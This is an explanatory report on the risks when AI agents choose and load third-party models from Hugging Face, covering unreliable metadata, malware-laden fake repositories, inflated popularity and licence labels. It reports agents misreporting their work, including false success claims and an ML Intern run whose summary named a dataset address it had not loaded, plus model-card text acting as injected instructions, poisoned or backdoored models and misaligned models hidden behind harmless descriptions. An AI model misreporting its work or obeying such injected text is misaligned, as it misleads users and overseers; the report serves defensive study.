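# Risks when AI agents choose and load third-party models from public registries

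## Model registries and the agents that load from them

A model registry is a public website where anyone can publish trained machine-learning models for other people to download. No editor approves uploads before they appear. The largest registry is Hugging Face, run by a company of the same name. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, call it the primary global platform since 2019 for sharing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. By late 2026 the site held more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million small hosted applications known as Spaces, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn survey. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news digest of the company's August figures, just 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of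 downloads, while 85.6% of models have never reached 200.

People use open models partly because they are cheap. 凤凰网 reports that the open model GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, at an average cost of $3.99 per task, while the closed model Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at an average of $13.41 per task.

Until recently, people browsed model registries themselves, but AI agents now do it as well. These are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a search command or a shell. Hugging Face's *Agents* documentation explains how to connect ChatGPT, Claude Desktop, Cursor and other programs to its registry so that they can search for models. A user asks for a result, and the agent finds, downloads and runs a model, often with nobody watching.

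### What a repository holds

Each model is stored in a repository, a folder on the registry that belongs to one publisher. The repository's address combines the publisher's account name, called the namespace, with the model's name, as in Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B from Alibaba's Qwen team. The registry also keeps earlier versions of the folder. Each saved version is called a revision and has its own identifying code. A download request that doesn't specify a revision gets the newest one.

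| Part | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that training produced and that determine the model's behaviour |
| Configuration | A short settings file with the type of network and the size of its layers, which software needs to rebuild the model |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and rules for cutting text into numbered pieces |
| Chat template | A small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads |
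| Custom code (optional) | Python files that the loading library runs, if the user allows it, usually because the model has an unusual design |
| Model card | The description page, which the publisher or a program writes |
| Tags | Short labels for task, language, licence, file format and base model, which search filters use |

The page for IBOU's *ArseneLupin-mini-v1.0*, a small classification model, for example, has tags for English and French, a Qwen architecture and two file formats, and lists an Apache 2.0 licence. It has separate tabs for the model card and the files, and ready-made commands for running the model.

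Weights come in several file formats, and three matter most here:

- Pickle is a general Python format for saving objects, and it can run code when a program opens it.
- Safetensors stores only numbers and their layout.
- GGUF packs weights, settings and a chat template into a single file for running a model locally.

A repository may hold a full checkpoint, an adapter or a quantised copy, and which one it holds affects whom the user has to trust. A full checkpoint is a complete saved set of weights, which runs without any other model. An adapter is a small add-on that changes a base model when the two load together. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + BA (up to a scaling factor). If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 × 16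 and A at 16 × 4,096, the adapter holds 131,072, under 1% as many. This makes adapters quick to train and share. An agent that picks an adapter also picks a base model, because the adapter's settings specify one, usually in someone else's repository.

A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. Seven billion weights take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 at 4 bits. The rounding loses some precision, and the file no longer matches the original byte for byte, so a user cannot verify the copy by comparing it with the original. Third parties make nearly all of these copies. The AI Wire reports that Qwen itself published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the registry. The August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune builds, as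 the third-largest source of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google. An agent that searches for "Qwen, small enough for this laptop" will therefore mostly find files that Qwen did not make.

### One selection, step by step

Suppose a small firm asks a coding agent to sort incoming French emails by urgency, using a model that runs on the firm's own server and allows commercial use. The firm doesn't name a model, so the agent has to turn the request into search terms and limits: text classification, French, a permissive licence, and a size that fits the server's memory. It relies on its own reading of the request and on model names it learned in training, some of which may be badly out of date.

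Hugging Face's *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026) describes the company's command-line tool, which detects when an agent is running it and changes its output. When a person searches for models, the tool shows a table cut to the width of the screen, but an agent gets the whole record for every match: address, creation date, downloads, software library, likes, task, whether the repository is private, and all tags, including licence and base model. In the company's example, the record for Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B shows 21,156,913 downloads, 1,285 likes and an Apache 2.0 tag. The counts come from the registry, and most of the rest comes from the publisher. The record doesn't include malware scan results or show whether the account belongs to the organisation its name suggests.

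The agent narrows the matches to a few candidates, often by sorting on popularity. The tool may make this more likely, because the first example in its help text for model search sorts by downloads. Hugging Face notes that agents match against such examples far faster than they parse a description.

The agent compares the remaining models by reading their model cards, which state what data the publisher used, what scores the model reached and what uses the publisher recommends. All of this information comes from the publisher, the party the agent is trying to assess.

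An agent can download a model with one command and the model's address. A dry-run option lists the files and their sizes beforehand, which is enough to notice that a supposed model has no weights but not to learn what any file contains. Unless the agent asks for a fixed revision, it relies on the address still leading to the same publisher and files as before.

To load a model, a library reads the configuration, rebuilds the network, fills in the weights and, if the caller has allowed it, runs the repository's custom code. At this stage the agent relies on the file format and the library's settings, and it may never have looked at either. Some commands download and load a model in one step. For example, one line on the ArseneLupin page fetches an 8-bit copy and starts it as a local server, which leaves no natural moment for a check in between.

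The agent's first use of a model is usually brief. It runs a few sample emails, judges for itself that the labels look plausible, and tells the firm that the job is done. Some evidence on how far to trust such reports comes from Hugging Face, which gave two agents 18 registry tasks, such as deleting files or creating a branch, and then queried the site to check whether the work had been done. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, wrongly reported success in 2 of 163 runs on solvable tasks when it had the command-line tool and its reference guide, and in 11 of 163 when it had to write its own calls. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the figures were 3 and 10. Both models have since had successors. Each of these tasks could be checked with one query, which would not be enough to establish whether a classifier recognises urgency in French.

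### How common this is

Hugging Face began tracking agents in April 2026. Its software reads the settings that tools such as Claude Code leave in their environment and attaches the agent's name to each request. By early June, Hugging Face had counted 39,500 users and 48.6 million requests through Claude Code, and 34,800 users and 36.4 million requests through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both agents averaged more than a thousand requests per user.

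These figures cover every kind of request to the registry, including searches, uploads, dataset reads and deletions as well as model downloads. They are not a count of models loaded, and one download can involve many requests. They also exclude requests that agents make directly to the site, because only the company's Python library and the command-line tool built on it add the tag.

For later months, Hugging Face publishes shares of requests instead of counts. Its public dataset of agent usage shows that Claude Code made 23.9% of the tagged requests in June, Codex 19.8%, and Cursor's command-line agent 10.2%. Tools without a registered name made 37.7%. The AI Wire reports that Claude Code's share was 44.4% in July.

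Claude Code's share fell from 67.8% in April to 6.4% in May, while the share of unnamed tools rose from 4.5% to 59.8%. A change in labelling explains these shifts better than a mass departure of users does, and Hugging Face warns that the April figures reflect the uneven rollout of the tagging. The AI Wire instead reads Claude Code's fall as a sign that the market has no incumbent.

The dataset is more useful for distinguishing styles of use. In May, Cursor's command-line agent accounted for 15.4% of requests but 7.0% of users. Hugging Face interprets a wide gap between these shares as a sign that a small group of users is running heavy automated pipelines. Humans are least likely to check each choice in such pipelines. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, has written on X that most usage of Hugging Face now comes from agents. He does not define usage in the post, and the published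 data cannot confirm his claim because it covers only agents.

Agents add repositories to the registry as well as load models from it. 凤凰网 reports that clients with an agent tag created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026. An agent searching for a model will therefore sometimes choose among repositories that other agents created and described.

### ML Intern

Hugging Face's *ML Intern* is an open-source agent that can take a project from reading papers to publishing a finished model. A user describes a goal in plain English. The agent looks for papers, data and a base model, writes the training script, rents computing time, checks the results and tries again, for up to 300 turns by default. KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern* relays the company's result that the agent raised a small Qwen model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, from about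 10% to about 32% in under ten hours. *Self-Training Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a talk by a member of Hugging Face's open source team, presents coding assistants in general as tools for selecting models and launching training.

To do this, the agent uses a Hugging Face access token, and the guide recommends one with write permission. The agent asks before risky operations in interactive mode, but approves all of its own actions in headless mode, where it runs a single instruction to completion.

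KDnuggets asked an agent, in both interactive and headless mode, to find a dataset of film reviews and write a script that loads it, without training anything. In interactive mode, the agent wrote a script with the dataset's full address, cornell-movie-review-data/rotten_tomatoes, and left it for the user to run. In headless mode, it inspected the dataset at that address, but then wrote and ran a script that loads "rotten_tomatoes" with no namespace. Its closing summary told the user that the script loads the full address. The short name happened to work and the data was harmless, but a person reading only the summary would not have known that the agent had checked one address and loaded another.

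### How an agent's position differs from a person's

A researcher who downloads an unfamiliar model also takes a risk, and may well keep access tokens on the same laptop, but an agent's tokens are live in the session where the model loads. With ML Intern, malicious code hidden in a downloaded model could find a token that can alter the user's repositories, then use it to reach anyone who downloads from them.

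The agent also does not pause. People hesitate over an odd name or a page with no likes, or develop doubts during a break. Software makers have long used confirmation prompts to create such pauses, but these work poorly with agents, which cannot press a key. Hugging Face's tool instead refuses a destructive command, such as deleting a repository, and prints the option that skips the confirmation. This suits automation well, but it also puts the way to bypass the safeguard in the error message.

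A model card is written to describe a model to people, but an agent reads it in the same stream of text as its instructions and may carry out a sentence worded as a command. Agents take their next step from what they have just read, and Hugging Face's command-line tool makes good use of this. Many of its commands end with a hint that names the exact next command to run, which Hugging Face calls a rail for the agent. A hint from the official tool is trustworthy, but a model card comes from whoever opened the account.

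A person who picks the wrong model has usually made one mistake, but an agent tends to follow a rule and repeat its faults on every run. The rule might be "take the most downloaded match", and it might come from an instruction file that a team shares across its projects. KDnuggets suggests headless mode for nightly experiments, so a poor rule could go wrong thirty times before anyone reads a log.

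### Three ways a choice can turn out badly

In the simplest case, code from the repository runs on the machine. This can happen before the model produces any output, and the damage depends on what the machine can access. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a supposed Llama model whose files contained a credential stealer instead of weights. Hugging Face disabled it the same day, and JFrog found no real victim.

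A model's files can also be in order and run no stray code when loaded, while its weights still produce harmful or false output. This may happen all the time or only when a chosen trigger appears, in which case the model is said to have a backdoor. Isolating the machine does little to prevent this harm, because it comes from people or other programs acting on the model's output.

The agent may also choose the wrong model. This is probably the most frequent of the three problems, because it doesn't require an attacker. The licence may forbid commercial use, or the model may be too weak for the task or handle only English. Such a model can pass every security check. An English-only model would still label every French email it received, so the firm's logs would look normal.

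## What registry metadata says, and how often it is wrong

Before downloading a model, an agent sees only its metadata, which consists of its search record and its card. Both come mostly from a single text file. According to *Model Cards*, Hugging Face's guide for publishers, this file begins with structured fields that the registry uses to build the tags, the licence label, the link to the base model and the scores on the model's page. Anyone who can edit the file can change all of these at once.

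Many training libraries automatically fill in some metadata fields when they upload a model. For models built with Transformers, Hugging Face's loading library, the registry infers the task from the configuration file unless the publisher overrides it. The guide doesn't describe anyone checking a declared licence, base model or dataset against the files.

| Field | Who sets it | Who checks it | What it does and does not prove |
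|---|---|---|---|
| Repository name | Publisher | Nobody | Gives an address. Does not prove that the named model is inside |
| Publisher | Whoever registered the account | Hugging Face verifies some organisations | Shows which account controls the files now. Does not prove who runs the account, and names can change hands |
| Downloads | Registry, by counting file requests | Registry | Shows that programs asked for certain files. Does not count people |
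| Likes | Any account holder | Nobody checks that the account has used the model | Shows that accounts clicked a button |
| Trending rank | Registry, from recent activity | No separate check on whether the activity is genuine | Shows recent attention, real or bought |
| Task tag | Registry or publisher | The web form accepts only valid task names | Gives the broad type of task. Does not cover quality |
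| Base model | Publisher or training library | Nobody routinely | Records a claim about ancestry |
| Licence | Publisher | Nobody routinely | States the publisher's terms. Does not prove a right to grant them |
| Reported scores | Publisher, or other users who propose an edit | Hugging Face, for scores with a "verified" badge | Gives a result on one benchmark, often one the publisher chose |
| Card text | Publisher, a script or a language model | Nobody before it appears | Describes the model as its publisher wants others to see it |

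A repository named after a model may not contain one. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a wave of fake Qwen2 repositories on Hugging Face. One of the most popular contained no neural network.

### What downloads and likes measure

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the server counts a download whenever a program requests a chosen file, usually config.json, even if the program only requests information about the file and doesn't fetch it. Hugging Face doesn't deduplicate the counts by user, so one team's test pipeline that loads a model afresh on every run can add hundreds of downloads a week.

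Download counts can be too low or too high. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a repository without any of the files that the registry counts can show no downloads even when people use it. For GGUF models every file counts, so someone who downloads a whole repository with ten quantised versions adds ten to the count.

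Hugging Face's own reports differ on how concentrated downloads are. In its spring review of open models, Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, and that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads. Its August figures put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at 85.6%. Growth in the registry can't explain the difference, because it went from about 2 million models to about 3 million, and even if none of the new models had been downloaded, the share would have risen only to about two thirds. The two reports probably count in different ways. The registry may also have revised its totals. In June 2026 users noticed all-time counts falling from one day to the next, and a reply in their thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, recommends treating such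 drops as corrections to the counter.

Likes are even scarcer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected every public model on the site in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and larger than 300 mebibytes, only 66,909 had two or more likes. The other 93% had at most one, so likes are little help to an agent comparing them.

Among those 66,909 models, the correlation between downloads and likes was 0.36, where 1 means both counts rank the models in the same order and 0 means no relation. The download count also covers only the past 30 days, while likes accumulate for as long as the model exists.

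Wu and colleagues compared the top tenth of models with the bottom 80%. The models most popular by downloads had cards with a median length of 451 words, against 234 for the less popular ones. A classifier given only repository features, such as card length, file counts and links, identified the popular model in a random pair about 86% of the time, and card length was the most useful feature. An agent that prefers a model because it is "popular and well documented" is therefore partly counting the same evidence twice. Publishers also control most of these repository features.

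### The study of 500 sentiment models

In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of whether metadata predicts quality. In August 2024 they found 1,207 models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and kept the 500 with the most downloads. The 100 most downloaded accounted for over 99.99% of downloads.

The researchers ran the models on tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news, first as downloaded and then after further training on each dataset. They divided the texts into easy, ambiguous and hard, based on how easily a reference model had learned them. For each group, they compared the models' download ranks with their F1 scores. F1 is a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

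The more popular models did slightly better when used without further training. The correlation between popularity and performance was about 0.20 to 0.27 in six of the seven comparisons, and was not significant in the seventh, on hard tweets. Likes predicted performance less well than downloads did. After further training, the correlation turned slightly negative on easy and ambiguous texts and stayed slightly positive on hard ones. Popularity is therefore a weak guide to choosing a model to use unchanged, and close to useless for choosing one to train further.

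Kadasi and colleagues illustrate this with oliverguhr/german-sentiment-bert, which ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by F1 score on easy tweets. The model is for German and the tweets are in English, so the gap is less damning than it looks. But the example does show that users can't tell from a download count whether a model suits the language of their text, and the firm with the French emails needs to avoid that kind of mismatch.

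Four annotators also each read all 500 model cards and recorded whether the card gave the information for each of 39 items in Hugging Face's card template in full, in part or not at all. About 81% of the cards lacked the details that the template asks for about the model itself, 80% lacked details of training, 74% had nothing on evaluation, and 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations.

A smaller finding may matter more for an agent. In 23% of the models, the output labels had names such as "Label0" and "Label1", and it was hard to tell which one meant positive. An agent that guesses wrong will reverse every answer, even if the model works perfectly.

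More complete model cards correlated with more downloads (0.62) but only weakly with better performance (0.23 at most). An agent can use a thorough card to learn what the publisher intended with less guessing, but the card's thoroughness is poor evidence that the model is good.

About 88% of the models tested in the study scored lower on the researchers' three datasets than on whatever data their authors had used. That doesn't establish the study's best-known result, that about 88% of authors overstate their models' performance. Almost none of the model cards named the evaluation dataset, so the researchers had to use their own, and the lower scores may reflect the change of data. The comparison also covered perhaps 130 of the 500 models, because about 60% reported no score and the researchers set aside others that used a different measure or failed to run.

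Most models do worse on unfamiliar text, even when their developers report scores honestly. The models averaged an F1 score of 0.41 on 1,000 Reddit comments that the researchers had labelled for the test, compared with 0.74 in the model cards. Part of that gap may come from the labels, since the annotators agreed with one another only moderately. Whatever the cause, the firm should expect a lower score on its own emails than the model card reports.

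The study covers one task and models published before September 2024, most of them small classifiers. The researchers lacked the computing power to test large language models, so the correlations they found may not hold for the Qwen and Llama derivatives that fill the registry today.

Hugging Face has since changed how scores reach a model's page. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that benchmark datasets can now collect results from model repositories across the site, with a public history of each submission. Hugging Face gives a "verified" badge to a result if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service with a standard tool, and a "community" badge if another user proposed the result and the publisher has not yet accepted it.

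A verified score isn't invented, but the model may still have seen the test questions during training. The score is also weak evidence of how well the model handles French emails unless the benchmark contains similar text. No one seems to have published a count of how many scores carry the verified badge. Rerunning the evaluations behind a large sample of reported scores, on the original datasets, would measure overstatement directly, but no one appears to have done this.

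### Fields that programs fill in

Much wrong metadata is unintentional. Some of the clearest signs of automation are in the base-model field. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), a study of how models descend from one another, filtered out parents given only as bare names such as "bert-base-uncased", parents given as folders on somebody's computer, and models listed as their own parent. A training script that records where it loaded the base model from could easily produce such a folder path, which an agent can't use to find the base model.

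More often the field is empty. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing models efficiently, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found that 74.2% had no information about their model family. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Some of these are original models with no parent model to list, so the figures overstate the number of omissions.

Cards that mention an ancestor often name the original model at the top of the family tree and leave out the immediate parent, which is the model the publisher started from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed over 800,000 models and found that about 36% had no card. Including those, about 60% had no useful information about the model's ancestry. Based on a manual check of 500 cards, the paper estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent, which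 is at most about a fifth of all models. These numbers are rough because a language model read most of the cards, and they are two years old.

The skipped generation matters because any step can introduce new behaviour. Suppose someone fine-tunes a Qwen model on poisoned data, and someone else quantises the result but lists only Qwen as the base. An agent that checks the declared parent will find a reputable company and miss the poisoned model in between.

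In May 2026 Hugging Face added a "Base only" switch to its search page that hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies (Hugging Face, 2026). The registry's other links between related models depend on uploaders declaring the parent model. If the switch does too, the search will still show a fine-tune whose uploader left the parent field blank.

Nobody seems to have measured how often a model's declared parent is wrong. *TensorDex* reports that users frequently copy metadata from other repositories, or edit it so that it no longer shows the model's true lineage, but gives no rate.

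Copying a model card can also make other metadata fields wrong. When a bot converts a model to GGUF and reuses the original card, the card lists benchmark scores measured before the model's weights were rounded. A fine-tuned model that keeps its base model's card also keeps the list of supported languages, although further training in English may have made its French worse. Language models now write cards too, and the share they write has probably grown, since agents create about one in seven new repositories. The error rate of these cards is unknown.

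Task tags also have no measured error rate. When the registry infers the tag from the configuration file, the tag shows only the general type of model, such as one that sorts text into classes, so a sentiment model and an urgency model can have the same tag. Some models have no task tag, so a search that filters by task will miss them.

### Licences

Licence labels have had more scrutiny. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found that 65% of model repositories on Hugging Face had no licence. Incorrect licence labels are harder for an agent to detect than missing ones, which it can handle by skipping the model.

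*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,077 models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These licences allow commercial use but require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Even among models and datasets from major organisations, only 1.5% had both. By contrast, 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the same audit had both.

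The researchers argue that without these documents a user may fall outside the licence and be subject to ordinary copyright. This legal uncertainty is real, but the audit measures missing documents, not false labels. A company that labels a model it trained itself "Apache 2.0" most likely intends to offer it under that licence. The firm with the French emails faces a greater risk from a publisher who had no right to offer those terms.

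A model's licence label can be wrong because someone built on restricted work and relabelled the result. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into software projects and found that in 35.5% of cases the project dropped the model's restrictive clauses by adopting a permissive licence. The rate may differ for derivative models on the registry, but nothing in the licence field prevents the same relabelling there. An agent can compare a model's label with its base model's, but only if the publisher has declared the correct base model.

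Restrictions that come from training data are harder to trace. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of such relabelling, notes that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data. It also treats the label "other" as unknown, because reading each custom licence takes too long. An agent could read those licences in seconds, but it won't find the models if it filters its search by "Apache 2.0".

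### A copied card at the top of the trending list

On May 7, 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer found a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model among the top trending models on Hugging Face. The repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, had a model card that matched OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's PDF, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The one difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

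The repository ranked first in trending, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and the list of likes supports this. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had usernames made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only 10 fit neither pattern. A person who opened the list might have noticed these patterns, but an agent that reads the search record gets only the total number of likes.

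Some of these accounts also followed another publisher, anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories on April 24. These repositories contained nearly the same malicious script, and their names borrowed from Qwen, DeepSeek and other well-known model families. Hugging Face removed Open-OSS/privacy-filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

Most of the fields in the table above would have made the fake look genuine. Copying a model card can also copy the original's tags, licence and scores, and the attackers appear to have faked the model's popularity. They could not copy OpenAI's namespace. The creation date could also have raised suspicion, although a genuine OpenAI release could plausibly attract as much attention in its first day.

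TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported that the malware had gone out to more than 240,000 computers. The download count measures requests, so it can't show how many computers received the malware. A single machine could have made all 244,000 requests in 18 hours, which is fewer than four a second. HiddenLayer gives no number of victims.

### Whether false popularity wins users

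Field experiments on software packages suggest that inflated counts may have less effect than the case implies. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, took 622 new Python packages with public code on GitHub, a site for sharing source code, and picked 100 at random. People they knew starred all 100 (a star is GitHub's version of a like), and 25 also got 50 stars each from a commercial seller. Compared with packages left alone, the median package gained 19 stars in the group without bought stars and 69 in the group with them. Over the following months, neither group drew detectably more downloads, and the stars brought no extra contributions to the code.

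In a second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times from the Python Package Index, the main registry for Python software, with 19,102 other packages as a comparison. The false downloads did not detectably increase real ones, but the experiment could rule out only average increases above about 73% of the mean. Shen and Sood also note that a single organisation installing a malicious package could be serious, and that no feasible experiment would detect an effect that small.

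The experiments and the privacy-filter case don't conflict, because only the experiments measured adoption. If most of the downloads in the privacy-filter case were fake, we can't tell from them whether the false popularity attracted any real users. The experiments also tested much smaller amounts of false popularity, with 69 stars compared to 667 likes, and 100 downloads compared to 244,000.

Shen and Sood also kept the numbers low enough that no repository would trend, so a higher count could influence only people who had already found the package. On Hugging Face, the fake ranked first in trending, where people who had never looked for it could see it. Earlier experiments that Shen and Sood review, including some on music downloads and crowdfunding, did find that early popularity leads to more popularity.

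The null result may not carry over to agents either. Shen and Sood think developers resist inflated counts partly because they suffer the consequences of a bad package and can look at its documentation and history. They write that this scrutiny is "largely absent" when a coding agent chooses with little oversight, and the abstract of the journal version (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026) repeats the warning. They tested no agents, so this is a conjecture that experiments on agents' choices could check.

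False downloads may influence agents more than they influence people. A person weighs a star count along with other impressions, so a few extra stars change little. If an agent always takes the most downloaded match, false downloads don't affect its choice until they put a model in first place, and then it picks that model every time. A hundred false downloads wouldn't put a new model first among English sentiment models, where the leaders are too far ahead, but they would be enough among French urgency classifiers if those have only a few dozen downloads each.

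## How agents choose between candidates

A search usually returns several models that fit the request, so the agent needs a rule for picking one. It can take the most popular model, match descriptions to the task, trust reported scores, or run the candidates on test items. The rule often comes from a skill, which is a text file of instructions written to teach agents how to use a particular tool.

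### Popularity first, descriptions second

skills.sh's *Hugging Face MCP Server*, a page in a public directory of skills, shows one from Hugging Face's own collection. It covers the company's MCP server, a service through which assistants search the registry. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI models to tools.) Its tips are to sort by downloads for "battle-tested options" and by trending score for whatever is popular now. But a high download count doesn't mean that anyone has tested the model in earnest.

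The skill also has worked examples, which agents tend to copy. In the example for "Find the best model for code generation", the agent searches for text-generation models that match "code", sorts them by trending score, and opens the model card of only the top result out of ten. An agent that took the same steps in early May 2026 to find a model for removing personal data could easily have opened only the fake Privacy Filter's card.

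A second example, which compares Llama with Qwen, is safer because it limits each search to the model maker's own account. A third searches for GGUF versions of Llama 3 and ranks them only by downloads, without limiting the account, even though third parties make most GGUF files.

The skill may have had little influence, since skills.sh had listed it for eight days and showed one install a week. But an agent without the skill sees much the same information. According to Hugging Face, the server's results include titles, owners, downloads and links.

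Ranking by downloads goes back at least to Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, an early design in which ChatGPT splits a request into tasks and finds a model on Hugging Face for each. The selection has three steps:

1. The system keeps only the models whose task type matches.
2. It ranks these by downloads and keeps the top K, because the descriptions of all of them wouldn't fit in one prompt.
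3. ChatGPT reads the K descriptions and returns the address of one model with a reason for the choice.

Shen and colleagues write in a footnote that downloads reflect popularity and quality "to some extent", which is about right given the weak correlations that Kadasi and colleagues later found. The order of the steps matters more, because the system ranks models by downloads before ChatGPT reads their descriptions. ChatGPT never reads about a good French classifier with 40 downloads if K more popular models share its task type. A model with enough fake downloads does reach the final step, where ChatGPT chooses based on descriptions the publishers wrote.

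An agent can also match on descriptions only when models have them. *PTMPicker* (2025), a tool that selects models using the information in their cards, started from 543,949 models, of which 253,561 had a card with any text. Its developers then kept only models with at least 2,000 downloads in the past month, leaving 5,069 for the evaluation, under 1% of the original set. The results therefore apply to popular models, and a firm that needs something as specific as French urgency labels may need a less popular one.

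Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026), in *HugSelect*, make the rule explicit. Their system extracts what each of 71,274 models can do from its description, adds metadata and opinions from community discussions, and computes a weighted sum:

score(m) = w₁x₁(m) + w₂x₂(m) + … + wₙxₙ(m)

Here x₁(m) is how well model m meets the first criterion and w₁ is how much the user cares about it. The user can see which criterion put a model first, but can't see this in a chatbot's recommendation. Language models may also recommend models that don't exist, a problem better documented for software packages.

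On 44 selection scenarios, HugSelect ranked models about as well as four commercial chatbots did. Its top-ten coverage of the correct answers was 0.61 for the exact model and 0.91 if any model from the same family counted. The correct answers were the models used in published studies, so the test measures agreement with other people's choices rather than safety. The gap between the two figures is still a useful warning, because lookalike repositories depend on an agent identifying the right family but choosing the wrong repository.

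### Reported scores

Another skill, *HuggingFace Best Model Finder* on skills.sh, has the agent query official benchmark leaderboards, drop models too large for the user's device, and return a table of scores. If the user doesn't mention a device, the agent ranks models by score regardless of size. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* documents the interface behind such rankings and recommends it for agents and scripts.

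Sorting by benchmark score will weed out careless publishers, and it is better than sorting by downloads when the benchmark resembles the task. But it offers little protection against malicious publishers and may favor those who are careful. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) warns that models on public hubs, "even those with high benchmark scores, cannot be blindly trusted", because an attacker can fine-tune a model to perform well while hiding a backdoor.

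### Testing the candidates

The most thorough comparison of selection rules comes from Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *You're Hired*. They studied how to pick a team of four language models that work on a problem together, which differs from the usual registry task of picking one. One pool had 10 models, all versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different fine-tuning data. The other had 32 models derived from independently contributed systems with very different specialities. The researchers tried nine selection algorithms:

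- Three use only descriptions. One picks the four most different texts, one asks a language model to choose, and one uses a classifier trained to predict a team's score.
- Three compare how the models behave on test questions.
- Two combine descriptions with test results.
- One has a language model interview every candidate and takes the four best.

The study tested algorithms for selecting teams of models against random choice, choosing the largest models, and choosing the models with the best individual scores. Each team then worked on school mathematics, questions that invite common misconceptions, and short programming tasks, using four methods of collaboration, for a total of 12 combinations per pool. No algorithm was best in every case, but good selection beat random choice or simple rules by up to 36.1%.

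Descriptions worked better here than their reputation suggests. In the pool of 32, teams that a language model chose from one-line descriptions beat the average random team in 10 of the 12 combinations, while teams chosen by interview did so in only 6. In the pool of 10 similar models, teams chosen from descriptions beat the random average in 6 combinations and teams chosen by interview in 9. Some margins were small, and the random average covers only five teams. The pattern still makes sense, because if publishers describe their models honestly and the models really differ, a line such as "math reasoning" gives the chooser most of the information it needs, whereas a general interview may not cover the speciality that matters.

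Cao and colleagues then tested selection with misleading descriptions. They took six models that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, gave them the same kind of harmless one-line description as the others, and put between one and six of them in a pool of ten. They repeated this ten times in random order and measured what share of each chosen team was sound. The paper ranks the selectors against chance in its text but gives the exact shares only in a chart.

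| Selector | What it goes by | Share of sound models in the team |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | 90% expected with one misaligned model in ten, 40% with six |
| Most different descriptions | One-line descriptions | Close to random |
| Filter, then descriptions ("Nested") | Test results, then descriptions | Above random |
| Interview ("Agentic Top-K") | Answers to four questions | Highest of all selectors |

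The descriptions contained no trace of the misalignment, so a selector that read only the descriptions could not detect it. Selecting for variety can even make a bad model more likely to be chosen, because its odd answers make it look distinctive. The interviewer had instructions to ask questions that expose faults, such as ones with a false premise or a checkable answer, and the candidates had to answer them.

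When the interviewer graded the ten similar models separately, it gave all of them 9 or 9.5 out of 10. The scores differed only after the researchers showed it the transcripts side by side and forbade it to default to ties. Any agent that runs its own tests should compare candidates the same way.

The result probably wouldn't hold for a backdoored model. Asking four ordinary questions can identify a model that answers such questions badly, but a backdoored model answers them normally.

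Testing also takes a lot of time and computation. The methods that compare behaviour used up to 887 development questions per candidate, or about 28,000 answers for 32 models. An interview takes only four answers per candidate plus the grading, but even that can be slow. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) tested interviews on a related problem, choosing among eight AI agents that run as online services. A text search took 0.57 seconds and put the right agent first for 20 of 24 requests (83%). Adding interviews increased the time to about 101 seconds per request and lowered the share of correct first choices to 74%, although the right agent made the top three slightly more often.

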